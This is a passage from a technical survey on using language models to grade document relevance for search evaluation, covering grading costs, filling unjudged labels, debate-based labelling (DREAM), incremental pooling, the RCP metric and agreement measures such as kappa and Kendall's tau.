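One of their queries asked whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked. A passage about overcooking lobster tails got 1 for exactness and 2 for each of the other three criteria, for a total of 7 and a label of 2. A passage comparing the meat of the tail, claws and knuckles got 2 for topicality and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 5 and a label of 1. The fifth call and the human assessors both gave the same labels as the sums.

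The separate grades show roughly why a passage lost marks, which UMBRELA's single number doesn't. Farzi and Dietz also found that splitting the task helped small models more than large ones. In a 2024 competition, their method's ranking of search systems had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ranking, although it used a model with only 8 billion parameters. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues published the competition's 42 sets of labels in *Judging the Judges* (2025). Other entries filtered out irrelevant passages before grading the rest, averaged several prompts, or trained a model on human labels.

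### What grading costs

The table shows how many calls each design needs for 100 passages on one query.

| Design | Model returns | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | A grade | 100 |
| Four criteria, then a sum or a fifth call | Four grades and a label | 400 or 500 |
| Every pair, in both orders | The better passage | 9,900 |
| Arabzadeh and Clarke's sample of pairs, in both orders | The better passage | under 1,400 |
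| Separate lists of ten | An order, or ten grades | 10 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to the price, because providers charge by the amount of text. Grading ten passages in one call still means sending all ten, but the instructions are sent once instead of ten times. That can be a large saving when the passages are short.

*The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that GPT-4o graded about 9,200 query-passage pairs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning Track for $9.50, or about a tenth of a cent each. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), which tested searches that match images with captions, grading in lists made a more expensive type of model affordable. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, labelled 6,554 image-caption pairs in 200 calls for about $6. More elaborate methods cost more. The full version of Schmidt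 and colleagues' method takes more than 200 calls of ten passages each for every query's pool of 150 passages, and the model reads each passage more than 15 times on average.

At a tenth of a cent per pair, labelling all 309,000 pairs in the Cranfield II collection would cost a little over $300, so complete labels are affordable again for small collections. Labelling TREC-8's 26 million pairs would cost about $27,000, and probably more because news articles are longer than web passages. A single query over MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages would cost about $9,000, so large collections still need pools.

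Another way to save money is to replace most model calls with ordinary software. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests small programs that label documents using text patterns and lists of terms. Without human labels, the programs did better than a cheap pointwise grader on two TREC collections, but worse than a stronger listwise one on three others.

### Filling gaps, replacing labels and grading live searches

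The cheapest way to use a model grader is to keep the human labels and have the model grade only the unjudged documents in each system's top ten results. Thakur and colleagues needed 1,064 new human labels to cover such documents in Touché 2020, and a model could produce that many for a dollar or two. But the scores then combine human and model grades. If the model gives higher grades than the assessors did, the systems with the most unjudged results benefit most.

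Replacing all the labels avoids this mixture, because the model regrades every document in the pool, including those that people have already judged. Any leniency in its grades then applies to every system. TREC used UMBRELA this way in its 2024 track on retrieval for chatbots. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the model graded pools averaging 360 passages for 301 topics, or about 108,000 pairs. People graded the full pools for only 27 topics, which allowed a direct comparison with the model's grades.

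Upadhyay and colleagues had UMBRELA regrade passages that TREC's assessors had already judged, and found that the order of the retrieval systems stayed much the same (Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 0.94). This is evidence that model grades can replace human labels, but it doesn't show that the two can be mixed, or that model grades are accurate for passages that no assessor saw.

Grading live searches is harder because a real user's query has no labels and no description of what the person wanted. Someone who types "black bears" might want to read about attacks, diet or a sports team. Thomas and colleagues had descriptions of what the searcher wanted in both of their test sets, and they expected labels for queries sampled from a running search engine to be less accurate. They also suggested using models to grade private documents that human assessors aren't allowed to read, but they couldn't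 tell from their experiments whether this would work.

nDCG@10 is also a poor choice for live searches unless several systems answer the same queries, because the ideal list would contain only the system's own results. The share of top-ten results graded 2 or higher is easier to interpret. A change in that share could come from the search engine, the users' queries or the grader, so a fixed set of queries and documents like Bing's is useful for ruling out the grader.

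## What happens when a model labels the documents that people missed?

Having a model regrade passages that people have already labelled shows only whether the two sets of grades rank systems alike. To test whether a model can supply missing labels, researchers hide some of the human labels, have the model replace them, and check whether this restores the original ranking of systems. Two groups did this in 2024 with models that are now well out of date. Work from 2026 applies newer methods to documents that people never labelled, where the right answer is harder to know.

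### Hiding labels and restoring them

Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (*LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, 2024) used the passage labels from three years of TREC's Deep Learning Track. They randomly deleted between 10% and 90% of the relevant labels, taking the same proportion from grades 1, 2 and 3. A model then graded the passages that had lost their labels, using a prompt with two examples of each grade. The table compares how nDCG@10 ranks the runs under the repaired labels and under the full labels, after a 90% deletion. It gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

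| Collection | Runs | Gaps counted as irrelevant | Filled by Vicuña-7B | Filled by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2021 | 62 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

On the 2021 data, treating unlabelled documents as irrelevant put about one in four pairs of runs in the wrong order. Using GPT-3.5's labels for those documents reduced that to about one in 25, and even labels from Vicuña, a small open model, recovered most of the order. Without the examples in the prompt, tau on the 2019 data varied much more between trials and sometimes fell below 0.8.

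The models' training data might have included some of the passages and their labels. To check whether this mattered, Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the 90% deletion on the track's 2023 labels, which were less likely to be in that data. BM25 scored 0.263 with the full labels, 0.272 with GPT-3.5's repairs and 0.155 with Vicuña's. So GPT-3.5 probably wasn't relying on memorised labels, although one run isn't enough to tell whether the repaired labels would rank systems in the same order.

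The test was easier than filling real gaps, for two reasons. The labels were deleted at random, whereas real gaps mostly affect unusual systems. The deleted labels also all had a grade of 1 or higher, meaning assessors had considered each of those passages at least related to the query, so the models never had to reject an irrelevant one. A grader that gave every missing passage a 2 might also have recovered much of the order, but it would be useless on a real list of unjudged results.

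### Lenient grades next to strict ones

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested a more realistic pattern of missing labels on TREC's 2023 track for conversational search, in which a system answers questions in a dialogue and considers the user's circumstances. Assessors had graded the top ten passages from each of 28 runs on a scale from 0 to 4. For each run in turn, the researchers removed the labels of passages that no other run had returned, as if the run had not been included in the pooling. GPT-3.5 then graded those passages, and the researchers compared the run's resulting rank with its rank under the human labels.

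Runs landed further from their correct position in the ranking when GPT-3.5 had to grade more of their top ten results. The model gave much higher grades than the assessors did. On a sample of 917 passages, it gave the highest grade to 222, while the assessors gave it to 23. The model's average grade was 1.95, compared with 1.30 for the assessors.

A small example shows how generosity distorts the comparison. Two systems return only passages that an assessor would give a 1, so they deserve to tie. Assessors have graded all ten of the old system's results. The new system returns five of the same passages, at the odd ranks, and five unjudged ones at the even ranks. The model gives a 2 to every passage it sees. With the grade as the gain, nDCG@10 is:

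| Labels | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, gaps counted as irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Human labels, gaps filled by the model | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Every passage graded by the model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every passage graded by assessors | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using a model to label only the documents that people missed replaces a bias against the new system with a bias towards it. The old system's score also falls, although none of its labels changed, because the documents that the model grades 2 enter the ideal ranking and raise the total that nDCG divides by. If the model instead regrades every document, the comparison between the two systems is correct, even though every grade is wrong.

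Real graders' errors vary, but regrading the whole pool also worked well for Abbasiantaeb and colleagues. Cohen's kappa between GPT-3.5's labels and the human labels was only 0.27, but ranking the 28 runs by nDCG@5 with GPT-3.5's labels gave a tau of 0.85 against the human order, and the ten best runs were in exactly the same order. The researchers therefore advise regrading the whole pool when a new system has many unjudged results.

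A Llama 3 model, by contrast, placed each run close to its proper rank however many missing labels it had to fill in. The researchers attribute this to its closer agreement with assessors. But the version they name for this test had not been trained on the track's labels, and it agreed with assessors much less than GPT-3.5 did on the sample (a kappa of 0.13 against 0.54), so the reason for its success is unclear.

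### Two models that start on opposite sides

In 2026, Ban and colleagues tried to make the labels more accurate. Their method, DREAM, uses two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy receives the query, its known correct answers and a passage. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one of those answers, so the method only works for queries whose answers are known.

1. The prompt tells one copy to start from the view that the passage is relevant, and the other from the view that it isn't.
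2. Each copy responds to the opposing view, quotes evidence from the passage and gives a label. It is free to change sides.
3. If the labels match, the program accepts them. If they don't, each copy reads the other's reasoning and tries once more.
4. If they still disagree, three crowd workers read the arguments and vote.

To test the method, the researchers drew 700 query-passage pairs from the seven datasets. Graduate-level annotators labelled 212 of them relevant and 488 irrelevant. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on relevant passages and its accuracy on irrelevant ones. For methods that pass some pairs to people, the figures cover only the pairs that the models labelled themselves.

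| Method | Irrelevant recognised | Relevant recognised | Balanced accuracy | Passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers, majority vote | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |
| One model | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| One model, least certain pairs to people | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| One model, least certain pairs to people | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 50% |
| DREAM | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |

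With the crowd workers' votes included, DREAM's balanced accuracy over all 700 pairs was 95.1%. DREAM and the single grader used the same Llama model, so the improvement came from the procedure. When it graded alone, the model labelled about half of the irrelevant passages as relevant. At that rate, more than half of the passages it labelled relevant would be irrelevant.

DREAM makes that mistake far less often, but irrelevant passages outnumber relevant ones, so even a low error rate produces many wrong "relevant" labels. It would correctly accept about 209 of the 212 relevant passages and wrongly accept about 40 of the 488 irrelevant ones, so about one in six of its "relevant" labels would be wrong. If the rate were similar across the whole benchmark, nearly 5,000 of the 29,824 added labels would be errors.

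Agreement between two copies of one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessors, because the copies can share a mistake. Ban and colleagues found that more rounds of debate didn't reliably reduce wrong agreements, and that adding copies or mixing different models didn't improve accuracy. The order of the debate mattered little, and swapping the starting positions changed only 22 of 676 labels.

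The annotators who supplied the correct labels also read a model's arguments before deciding. A smaller Llama model wrote the arguments, for and against each passage's relevance, and they may have drawn the annotators' labels closer to DREAM's. Reading the debate clearly affected the crowd workers, raising their balanced accuracy from 87.3% to 92.0% on the pairs that the models couldn't settle.

### Which systems gained from the new labels

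Ban and colleagues collected the top ten passages from 25 systems, which gave 296,053 query-passage pairs. A simple model filter discarded the plainly irrelevant pairs, and DREAM labelled the remaining 116,622. People had to decide the labels for 4,056 of these, which cost about $506.

On average, 17.1% of a system's top ten results were relevant passages that were previously unlabelled. This share ranged from 6.5% for Contriever, an embedding model, to 22.3% for MuGI, which uses a language model to expand the query before a BM25 search. The researchers call it Hole@10, a name that elsewhere means the share of results that are unjudged, whether relevant or not.

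Twenty of the 25 systems changed rank with the new labels. SPLADE, which matches words with learned weights, and MuGI moved up, while ANCE and SBERT, two older embedding models, moved down. The number of changed ranks doesn't show how far the systems moved. A single system climbing 19 places would change the ranks of 20 systems, because each of the 19 it passed would drop one place.

The ranking used Hit@10, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten, which responds to new labels differently from nDCG@10. Arctic, a recent embedding model, had more newly found relevant passages than BM25 (20.8% of its results against 14.6%), but its Hit@10 rose by only 0.11, compared with 0.23 for BM25. Arctic had already returned a labelled passage for about three quarters of the queries, and finding a second one doesn't raise Hit@10. The nDCG@10 order probably shifted in favour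 of MuGI and the two other systems that rewrite queries, since their scores rose while most of the others fell.

As a further check on the new labels, the researchers had a small Llama model answer each query from the retrieved passages, and GPT-4o marked the answers right or wrong. They then counted how often the answer's correctness matched the search's success, defined as having at least one passage labelled relevant in the top ten. This agreement rose from 70% to 84% with the new labels, and the pattern was similar when Qwen and Gemma models wrote the answers. Many searches counted as failures under the old labels had probably succeeded. But agreement would also rise if most answers were right and careless labelling counted almost every search as a success, so the check can't confirm individual labels.

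Ban and colleagues argue that the benchmark is now fair to future systems as well, because the last few systems they added to the pool contributed almost no new relevant passages. That shows how much the 25 systems overlap, but a system that searches in a new way could still find relevant passages that none of them returned, as the Sabir run did in 2005.

### A pool that grows with each new system

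Another solution is to add documents to the pool as new systems join. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, researchers at JPMorganChase had GPT-4.1 grade every document that a set of systems returned, from 0 to 2. When a new system joins, the model grades only the documents that no earlier system returned, and the existing grades stay the same. All the grades therefore come from the same source, which avoids the mixture that caused trouble in 2024.

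The test used 11 systems: five embedding models, the same five combined with BM25, and BM25 alone. Each returned 100 documents per query on four datasets. Many of these documents were the same across systems, so GPT-4.1 had to grade about 650,000 query-document pairs instead of 1.9 million. The table compares the nDCG@10 scores computed with GPT-4.1's labels to those computed with the existing human labels.

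| Dataset | Known relevant documents per query | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the same order | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance questions) | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 49 of 55 | +51% |
| TREC-COVID | about 490 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 43 of 55 | +0.1% |
| NQ (questions about Wikipedia) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 50 of 55 | +17% |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 49 of 55 | +43% |

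Most of the pairs that changed order were close. The researchers randomly resampled the queries 10,000 times and counted a pair as uncertain if its order under the human labels reversed in more than 5% of the samples. They found that only 7 of the 220 pairs changed order under the model's labels without being uncertain by this test.

Some systems gained much more than others, which can easily reverse a close comparison, though the researchers describe the gains as approximately uniform. On NQ, BM25's score rose by 46%, while the embedding model Nomic v2 gained 2%. On TREC-COVID, Nomic v2 gained 8.5% and Cohere's embedding model lost 17.5%, even though the average hardly moved.

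The results also depend on which model does the grading. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the whole TREC-COVID pool, it disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 27% of the documents, and about six of the 55 pairs of systems changed order. A team that changes graders partway through would therefore have to regrade the old documents.

The researchers tested what the open pool prevents by leaving out each family of models in turn and counting as irrelevant the documents that only that family had found. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order: ten on TREC-COVID, eight on FiQA, one on FinRAGBench-V and none on NQ. The largest loss for any system was 0.055. Grading the missing documents corrected all 19 pairs, but the comparison appears to treat the complete set of model labels as correct, which would guarantee that result. The experiment measures the harm from leaving documents ungraded and doesn't test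 whether the model graded them correctly.

### Why a new system can reorder the old ones

Adding documents to the pool never changes a system's DCG@10, because its top ten results keep their grades. If this raises the ideal DCG for a query, every system's nDCG@10 on that query shrinks by the same factor, because the ideal is the same for all of them. The order of the systems on that query therefore doesn't change.

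The average over queries has no such guarantee, because the ideal DCG can grow for one query and not for another. In this example, a new system finds many good documents for query 1 and nothing new for query 2.

| | Ideal DCG | System A: DCG | System B: DCG | A: nDCG | B: nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, before | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Query 2, before | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
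| **Average, before** | | | | **0.600** | **0.575** |
| Query 1, after | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Query 2, after | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| **Average, after** | | | | **0.400** | **0.425** |

A still wins query 1 and B still wins query 2. But query 1 now counts for half as much, so B overtakes A even though neither system has changed.

In practice, the effect was tiny. The JPMorganChase researchers added their 11 systems in 500 random orders and checked whether any pair switched places as systems were added. No pair did on NQ or TREC-COVID. On FiQA, more than half of the orders produced a switch, but nearly always between two systems whose final scores differed by 0.000014. No pair more than 0.001 apart switched on any dataset. A new system that found far more relevant documents than the rest could have a larger effect, and the test included no rerankers.

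The team then used the method to choose a search system for financial news. Over four weeks they compared 62 configurations, and GPT-4.1 graded 766,350 query-document pairs for about $800. This collection had no human labels, so the work shows the method's cost but not its accuracy.

### Adding model labels to 190 million documents

*Q2D-Web* (Bykov, 2026) describes a much larger collection, with 190 million web pages and 70,000 queries in ten languages. Software agents wrote the queries by rephrasing what real users had asked. The collection has three sets of labels. The first records which pages the agents cited, the second comes from the rankings of a working search system, and the third is a combined set that adds a model's labels for pooled pages that had none.

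Thirteen retrieval systems ranked in largely the same order with all three sets of labels. The order varied much more by subject, language and type of query, so a company choosing a system for medical questions in German, for example, could learn more from a sample of such queries than from extra labels. Perplexity's *Q2D-Web Leaderboard* lets visitors see the results with each set of labels.

Some of this stability is expected. The combined set contains the other two, and the agents could presumably cite only pages that a search had shown them, so the three sets have a lot in common. The large number of queries also averages out errors that aren't systematic. But if all three sets are biased towards pages that the existing search system ranks highly, they could all produce the same wrong order.

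### Why the results differ

Model labels changed the ranks of 20 of the 25 systems in Ban and colleagues' study, while in the JPMorganChase study they kept 87% of the pairs of systems in the same order. These figures measure different things, and the studies also used different kinds of systems and labels. Ban and colleagues compared word matching, embedding models of several generations, rerankers and query rewriting, using labels with 1.9 relevant passages per query. Newly found passages made up three times as large a share of some systems' results as of others'. The 11 systems in the JPMorganChase study were more alike, since ten of them used the same five embedding models.

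Mixing human and model labels was also less of a problem for DREAM than for GPT-3.5 in 2024. About 81% of the relevant labels in DREAM's finished benchmark were new, so most of every system's score came from labels produced by the same procedure. In the GPT-3.5 experiment on conversational search, the old runs kept their human labels and only the new run depended on the model's labels.

The studies also draw favourable conclusions from opposite results. Ban and colleagues take a changed order of systems as evidence that the old labels were biased, while the JPMorganChase researchers take a largely preserved order as evidence that the model's labels are accurate. The order alone can't support either conclusion, because inaccurate model labels would also change it, and a model that shared the old labels' bias would preserve it.

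The human labels are a weak standard on both NQ and TREC-COVID. The model's ranking of the systems agreed best with the human ranking on NQ, where people had labelled about one relevant passage per query. Agreement was worst on TREC-COVID, which has by far the most human labels. The model may grade scientific articles badly, or 50 queries may be too few to separate similar systems. The human ranking could also be wrong, because ten of the 11 systems use embedding models newer than the TREC-COVID pool and may return relevant articles that nobody judged.

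Having people judge those articles, as Thakur and colleagues did for older systems on the same collection, would help to decide between these explanations.

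## Can model judgements separate systems that ordinary grades leave tied?

Even complete yes-or-no labels can leave strong systems tied at an nDCG@10 of 1. Schmidt and colleagues at Cohere, which sells rerankers, compared the nDCG@10 scores of 14 rerankers on NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR with 649 queries from 13 datasets. On 45.6% of the queries, all 14 scored 1, all 14 scored 0, or at least half of the 91 pairs tied.

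The share was 30.7% on BRIGHT, a benchmark that also has yes-or-no labels and where matching queries to the right documents takes some reasoning. On TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections, which have many graded labels per query, it was only 7.0% and 5.6%. So the ties come mainly from sparse yes-or-no labels, and fuller graded labels from people would remove most of them. Because such labels are expensive, Schmidt and colleagues used a language model to produce finer labels with a method they call Rubric-Calibrated Preferences (RCP).

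### Why neither grades nor comparisons are enough

Grades can follow the same standard for every query, but they are coarse. With four grades and a pool of 150 passages, at least 38 passages must share a grade. Comparing passages with each other gives a finer order, but the number of comparisons a passage wins doesn't show how good it is.

Yan, Qin and colleagues (2024) therefore combined the two kinds of judgement in *Consolidating Ranking and Relevance Predictions of Large Language Models through Post-Processing*. They asked a model whether each document answered the query, and used the probability of "yes" as its grade. They then changed these grades only as much as needed to make their order match the model's comparisons.

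*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding related mathematics problems, used only comparisons. For each of 1,000 queries, a model compared 150 candidates over 20 rounds, and a program paired candidates with similar numbers of wins. This took 1,500 comparisons per query instead of the 11,175 needed to cover every pair. The program then rescaled each query's results from 0 to 5, so the best candidate always got a 5. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that this candidate may be only the best of weak alternatives.

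### How RCP turns comparisons into gains

RCP starts with a pool of 150 candidates per query from three retrieval systems. The model grader, usually Qwen3.5-397B, reads them in groups of ten and scores each from −5 to 5. The program uses only the differences between scores in the same group, and converts each difference into a probability that document i is more relevant than document k:

p(i over k) = σ(s(i) − s(k)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

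s(i) and s(k) are the two documents' scores, and σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and 2 gives 0.88.

Each document appears in about 14 groups, mostly with different neighbours. To combine the results, the program fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from the outcomes of their contests. It gives each document one score, b, chosen so that

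P(i over k) = σ(b(i) − b(k))

comes as close as possible to the probabilities from all the groups. Adding 10 to every b for a query would leave these probabilities unchanged, so b scores from different queries can't be compared.

The grader then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The table gives the values that the program fitted for them on NanoBEIR.

| Criterion | Question about the document | Difficulty (β) | Discrimination (γ) |
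|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it clearly on the query's topic? | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| 2 | Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Does it discuss the exact thing the query names? | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Does it directly answer the main question? | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| 5 | Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 |

Difficulty and discrimination are terms from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who took different exams with some questions in common. RCP treats the documents as test-takers and the five criteria as the common questions:

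P(document i meets criterion c) = σ(γ(c) × (θ(i) − β(c)))

θ(i) = τ(q) × b(i) + α(q)

θ(i) is the document's relevance on a scale shared by all queries. β(c) is the relevance at which a document has an even chance of meeting criterion c, and γ(c) sets how sharply that chance rises with relevance. For each query q, τ(q) stretches the b scores and α(q) shifts them. The program chooses all these values to fit the grader's yes-or-no answers. Because τ(q) is always positive, the order of a query's documents stays as the comparisons left it.

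The gain is the average chance of meeting the five criteria, weighted by discrimination:

g(i) = Σ γ(c) × P(document i meets criterion c) / Σ γ(c)

RCP-nDCG@10 is ordinary nDCG@10 with g as the gain. Its ideal list is the ten documents in the pool with the highest gains.

Suppose A and B are good articles for a query about black bear attacks, and C and D are the best available for a query about a much rarer bear. Both pairs have b scores of 4 and 3. The first query has τ = 1.5 and α = −5, and the second has τ = 1 and α = −6.

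| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score, b | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Shared-scale relevance, θ | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Chance of being on topic | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Chance of being useful | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Chance of discussing the exact thing | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Chance of a direct answer | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chance of depth | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
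| **Gain, g** | **0.72** | **0.52** | **0.30** | **0.16** |

The criteria show that C is worse than B, which the comparisons alone can't show. If the other documents have negligible gains, a reranker that puts B above A scores (0.52 + 0.72 × 0.631) / (0.72 + 0.52 × 0.631), or 0.93, and one that puts D above C scores 0.87. With yes-or-no labels that marked all four documents as relevant, both rerankers would score 1.00.

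nDCG divides by the best score the pool allows, so a reranker that returns C and then D gets a perfect score even if both are poor. This division removes most of the benefit of the shared scale. In the human study described below, replacing the calibrated scores with uncalibrated ones changed which reranker won in only 7 of 289 cases. The shared scale matters more when scores aren't divided this way, such as when applying one relevance threshold to every query or reporting the average gain of a system's top ten.

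### More differences, but are they real?

Schmidt and colleagues counted two rerankers as separated on a dataset if a paired t-test found a significant difference between their scores at the 5% level. On NanoBEIR, nDCG@10 with the benchmark's own labels separated about 31 of 91 pairs (34.1%), while RCP-nDCG@10 separated about 58 (63.5%). Each NanoBEIR dataset has only about 50 queries, so testing on more queries should also separate more pairs, even with the benchmark's own labels.

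Most of the increase came from the criteria. When a document's gain was the share of criteria it met, with no comparisons, the metric separated 60.7% of pairs. It separated more, 68.6%, when it used comparisons without criteria and gave each query's best document a gain of 1 and its worst a gain of 0, much as Georgiev and colleagues do. But that rescaling leaves out the shared scale, so Schmidt and colleagues don't treat the share of separated pairs as evidence that a metric is correct.

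*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) found that model labels produced a very high rate of false positives, meaning significant differences between systems that human labels didn't support.

The new metric also changed the order of the rerankers. On NanoBEIR, ZeroEntropy's zerank-2 rose from last place to first, while Qwen3-Reranker-8B fell from first to ninth. ZeroEntropy trained its rerankers on language models' preferences, so a language model might favour their results when grading. Only human judgements can show whether the new order is better.

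### Forty-six annotators

Schmidt and colleagues hired 46 contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. The study covered queries from NanoBEIR, BRIGHT and ViDoRe v3, a collection of pages from business, government and educational documents. In each of 311 contests, three annotators graded the top five results from each of two rerankers for one query. They saw the documents mixed together in random order, without labels, scores or system names. They gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents.

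If we draw one document that the annotators rated useful and one that they didn't, the useful one has the higher RCP gain with probability 0.910. For the benchmark labels, the probability is 0.651, counting ties as half. Part of the difference arises because yes-or-no labels often tie. But RCP also did better when Schmidt and colleagues turned its gains into yes-or-no labels, marking as many documents relevant as the benchmark did. RCP then labelled 64.1% of the useful documents relevant, along with 7.3% of the others. The benchmark labelled 47.5% of the useful documents relevant, along with 17.3% of the others.

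The sample put the benchmark labels at a disadvantage, because 221 of the 311 contests came from queries where the two metrics ranked the rerankers differently. On the remaining 90 contests, the probability for the benchmark labels was 0.722, still well below RCP's 0.932.

The annotators' grades also determined which reranker won each contest. In 185 contests, only one of the two metrics gave the higher score to the annotators' winner, and RCP-nDCG was that metric in 134 of them (72.4%). Chance would give RCP-nDCG about 53% rather than 50%, because nDCG with the benchmark labels ties more often, and a contest where one metric ties can count only for the other. With ZeroEntropy's rerankers excluded, RCP-nDCG's share was 68.1% of 94 contests.

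Some of this agreement reflects which rerankers are better overall. Schmidt and colleagues predicted each contest using only the rerankers' results on other queries, and were right 65.7% of the time. RCP-nDCG matched the annotators in 77.9% of the contests where it didn't tie, so it does contain information about individual queries. The figure for nDCG with the benchmark labels was 51.9%.

The annotators also agreed with RCP-nDCG more often when the difference in scores was large. When two lists differed by at least 0.20, they chose the higher-scoring list 96.8% of the time. When the lists differed by less than 0.02, they chose it 47.2% of the time, which is close to chance. A difference that small on one query should therefore be treated as a tie.

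The annotators' questions closely resembled four of the five criteria. The study therefore shows that the model applied this definition of relevance much as people do, but it can't show that the definition suits every search. Individual grades were also noisy (0.571 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the analysis used averages and majority verdicts.

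### TREC's assessors as a second check

The 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections provide a more independent test, because assessors at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) graded the passages years before RCP existed. Schmidt and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model as the grader and compared RCP-nDCG@10 with nDCG@10 computed from the NIST grades.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
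| Pairs separated with NIST grades | 14 of 91 | 37 of 91 |
| Of these, pairs with the same winner under RCP-nDCG | 14 | 37 |
| Pairs separated by RCP-nDCG | 60 of 91 | 70 of 91 |
| Kendall's tau between the two orders of all 14 rerankers | 0.209 | 0.604 |

The perfect agreement in the second row covers only the clearest differences. When Schmidt and colleagues combined the two years, the NIST grades separated 39 pairs, and RCP-nDCG had the same winner for 36 of them. The low tau for 2019 means that the two measures put 36 of the 91 pairs in opposite orders, but the NIST grades showed no significant difference for any of those 36. Of the 60 pairs that RCP-nDCG separated that year, at least 46 have no significant result from the NIST grades to support them.

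Some of the model's distinctions may still be right. When Andrew Parry and colleagues had the 2019 passages regraded in 2025, the new grades separated 25 pairs, and RCP-nDCG gave the same winner in all 25. But neither set of human grades separated any of the five rerankers that RCP-nDCG placed highest. Someone choosing among those five would have to trust the model's distinctions without human confirmation.

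The comparisons can also be tested on individual pairs of documents. When the criteria alone left two documents tied but the NIST assessors graded them differently, the comparisons matched the assessors' order 67% of the time. When the grades came from the study's own annotators, the figure was 68%. The comparisons therefore do better than chance on these pairs, but they contradict the human grades about a third of the time.

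### Redundant documents and a fixed pool

RCP grades each document on its own, so it gives full credit to a second document that repeats the first. HotpotQA questions require two facts from separate documents, and RCP can give a second document about the first fact a higher gain than the only document with the other fact. When three other language models compared the benchmark's labelled documents with RCP's highest-rated ones, they judged the benchmark's better in all eight HotpotQA cases where they reached a decision. The annotators also graded documents separately, so their grades would rarely reveal this fault.

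Cohere funded the study, including the annotation, and two of the 14 rerankers are its products. The published rankings don't appear to favour these products, since both ranked lower under RCP-nDCG than under the benchmark labels on NanoBEIR, BRIGHT and ViDoRe v3. Schmidt and colleagues released the human grades and the model's scores, so others can check the analysis.

Once the grader has graded a pool, any reranker that reorders the same documents can be scored at no further cost. Grading cost about $3.72 per query on the TREC collections. A document from outside the pool needs new judgements and a new fit, which can shift the existing scores. Until then its gain is zero, as it is for a document with no human label.

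## How closely do model grades agree with human grades?

A model grader can disagree with human assessors about many documents and still rank search systems in nearly the same order. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa to compare the labels and Kendall's tau to compare the rankings.

### How poor labels can give a good ranking

Suppose systems A, B, C and D return an average of 8, 6, 4 and 2 relevant documents in their top tens. A poor grader marks 60% of the relevant documents as relevant, but also 40% of the irrelevant ones. In the last column, the grader is more lenient towards system D and marks 60% of its irrelevant documents as relevant.

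| System | Relevant in top ten | Marked relevant, same error rates for all | Marked relevant, lenient towards D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| B | 6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| C | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| D | 2 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| **Kappa with the true labels** | | **0.20** | **0.12** |
| **Tau with the true order** | | **1** | **0** |

With the same error rates for every system, the grader grades 60% of the documents correctly when chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is only 0.20. Its grades still put the systems in the correct order, because the errors shrink the gap between neighbouring systems from 2 documents to 0.4 without reversing it.

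Smaller gaps take more queries to detect. If the results and the errors are all independent, B scores higher than C about 57% of the time on a single query (counting ties as half), 90% over 50 queries and 99% over 200.

More queries don't help if the errors favour one system. In the last column, D moves from last place to first, while kappa falls only from 0.20 to 0.12.

### How often people disagree

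A model's agreement with an assessor is hard to interpret without a measure of how well a second person would agree with the same assessor. For 48 TREC-4 topics, NIST obtained three independent sets of labels, one from each topic's main assessor and two from other assessors. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) found that the labels differed substantially but produced almost identical rankings of the retrieval systems. NIST gives the mean Kendall's tau between the rankings as 0.938.

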